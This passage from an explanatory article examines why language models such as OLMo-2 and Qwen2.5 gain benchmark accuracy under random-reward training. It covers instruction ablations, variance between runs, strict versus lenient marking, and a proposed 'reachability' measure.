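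Mao and colleagues went further and removed the questions from the training text. They took the OLMo-2 checkpoint from 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which initially scored 20.5%, and trained it on different versions of the text. In most versions they kept an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the final answer in a set format. They always tested the model on real arithmetic questions.

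| Training text | Runs | Mean final score | Best final score | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction and arithmetic questions | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 3 | 15 |
| Instruction and arithmetic questions with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6% | 55.5% | 2 | 6 |
| Instruction and exam questions on other subjects | 16 | 23.3% | 86.5% | 2 | 1 |
| Instruction and random tokens | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 4 | 8 |
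| Random tokens alone | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 | 0 |

The model could reach 68.5% after training on random tokens in place of questions, as long as the instruction remained. When the team also removed the instruction, every score recorded during training was between 14.5% and 23%. Neither contamination of the training questions nor practice at solving them can explain gains from random tokens. The instruction presumably leads the model to write something like a mathematical solution, which random updates can then alter.

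The best scores, however, make the results look better than they were. With random tokens and the instruction, the mean score fell below the starting score. There is firm evidence that the instruction makes the model change more, as scores moved by an average of 12.6 points in either direction with it and 1.1 points without it. The difference in large gains, four with the instruction and none without it, could be due to chance. The two versions also differed in more than the instruction, because the team excluded digits and words such as "answer" and "solve" only from the version without it.

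Qwen2.5-7B showed the same contrast. Eight runs with the instruction and random tokens ended between 0% and 91.5%, while eight with random tokens alone ended between 43% and 51%.

### The spread between runs

Random rewards can destroy an improvement as well as create one. Among the twelve mid-training checkpoints that Mao and colleagues tested, the ones with the best and worst mean results were only 8 billion tokens apart. Of the 96 runs, 35 reached 50% accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at or above 50% at the end. In a separate experiment, the team used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones afterwards. Two of the five runs reached 78.5% and 90.5% by step 100 but finished at 1% and 3%, respectively.

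Large undirected changes may raise the mean score by themselves, because a model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but gain up to 86.5. This can't be the full explanation, since several checkpoints with similar starting scores got worse on average.

The null score should be the mean of all the runs. Reporting the best run reintroduces the answer key, because you can only find out that one run of 32 reached 68.5% by marking the answers. Mao and colleagues' main charts nevertheless emphasise the best run for each checkpoint.

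Some of the change is in how the models present their answers. All 15 runs that finished at 50% or above fell below 50% when the marking program required the answer line specified in the instruction. The best run in the table scored 86.5% under lenient marking and zero under strict marking. In one example from that run, the model correctly worked out that a customer who pays \$84 for three items at \$8 each should get \$60 back, but left out the required marker. The strict score therefore understates the model's ability, but a rise in the lenient score may partly reflect answers that the program can read more easily.

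### Reachability

Mao and colleagues propose measuring how far a model could improve with limited further training, which they call its reachability. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting model, $B$ the training budget, $\mathfrak{A}$ the set of permitted training procedures and $J$ the test score. Then

$$\operatorname{Reach}_B(\theta_0) = \sup_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \mathbb{E}_U\big[J(\mathcal{A}_B(\theta_0;U))\big]$$

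where $U$ stands for the random choices made in training. In words, it is the best average score that any permitted procedure can achieve. If the permitted procedures are those that never use the answer key, random-reward training is one of them, so its average gain sets a lower limit on how much the model could improve without being told which answers are right.

Models with the same accuracy can gain very different amounts from training with rewards. Two OLMo-2 checkpoints from pre-training both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic questions, but with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5% and the best from the other reached 55%. Very early in pre-training, neither correct nor random rewards helped. By the end of pre-training, correct rewards added an average of 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. Large gains from random rewards became common only in mid-training, when the developers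 added similar arithmetic word problems to the training data.

That change in the data is a likely reason for the later gains. The test questions were new to the model, but it had practised the methods they require. "Reachability" is a name for the resulting difference between checkpoints and doesn't identify what changed inside the model.

### What the accounts leave open

No single explanation accounts for all the results. Memorised answers may explain part of the gain on MATH-500, but they can't produce gains on newly generated arithmetic. Clipping can't explain gains in runs without clipping, and entropy rose in some successful runs and fell in some unsuccessful ones. The misalignment account doesn't explain why two models respond differently to the same answers and rewards. Mao and colleagues' account allows for that difference, but it doesn't predict which checkpoints will improve or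 explain why most runs from a promising checkpoint may still fail.

Different explanations can also hold in different cases. Qwen2.5-Math-7B may gain on MATH-500 through a mixture of recall, more Python and better formatting, while an OLMo-2 checkpoint gains on arithmetic by more often using a method it learned in mid-training. In each case, the model could already nearly do what raised its score. The clearest example is that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen's score without any training by making its answers begin with a sentence about Python.

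An average gain under random rewards therefore shows that the model was close to a higher score and could reach it without being told which answers were right. This also means that a higher score on the benchmark may not be evidence that the model learned from the rewards. The absence of a gain is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the ability, the algorithm may respond weakly to noise, or improvements in some runs may have cancelled losses in others.
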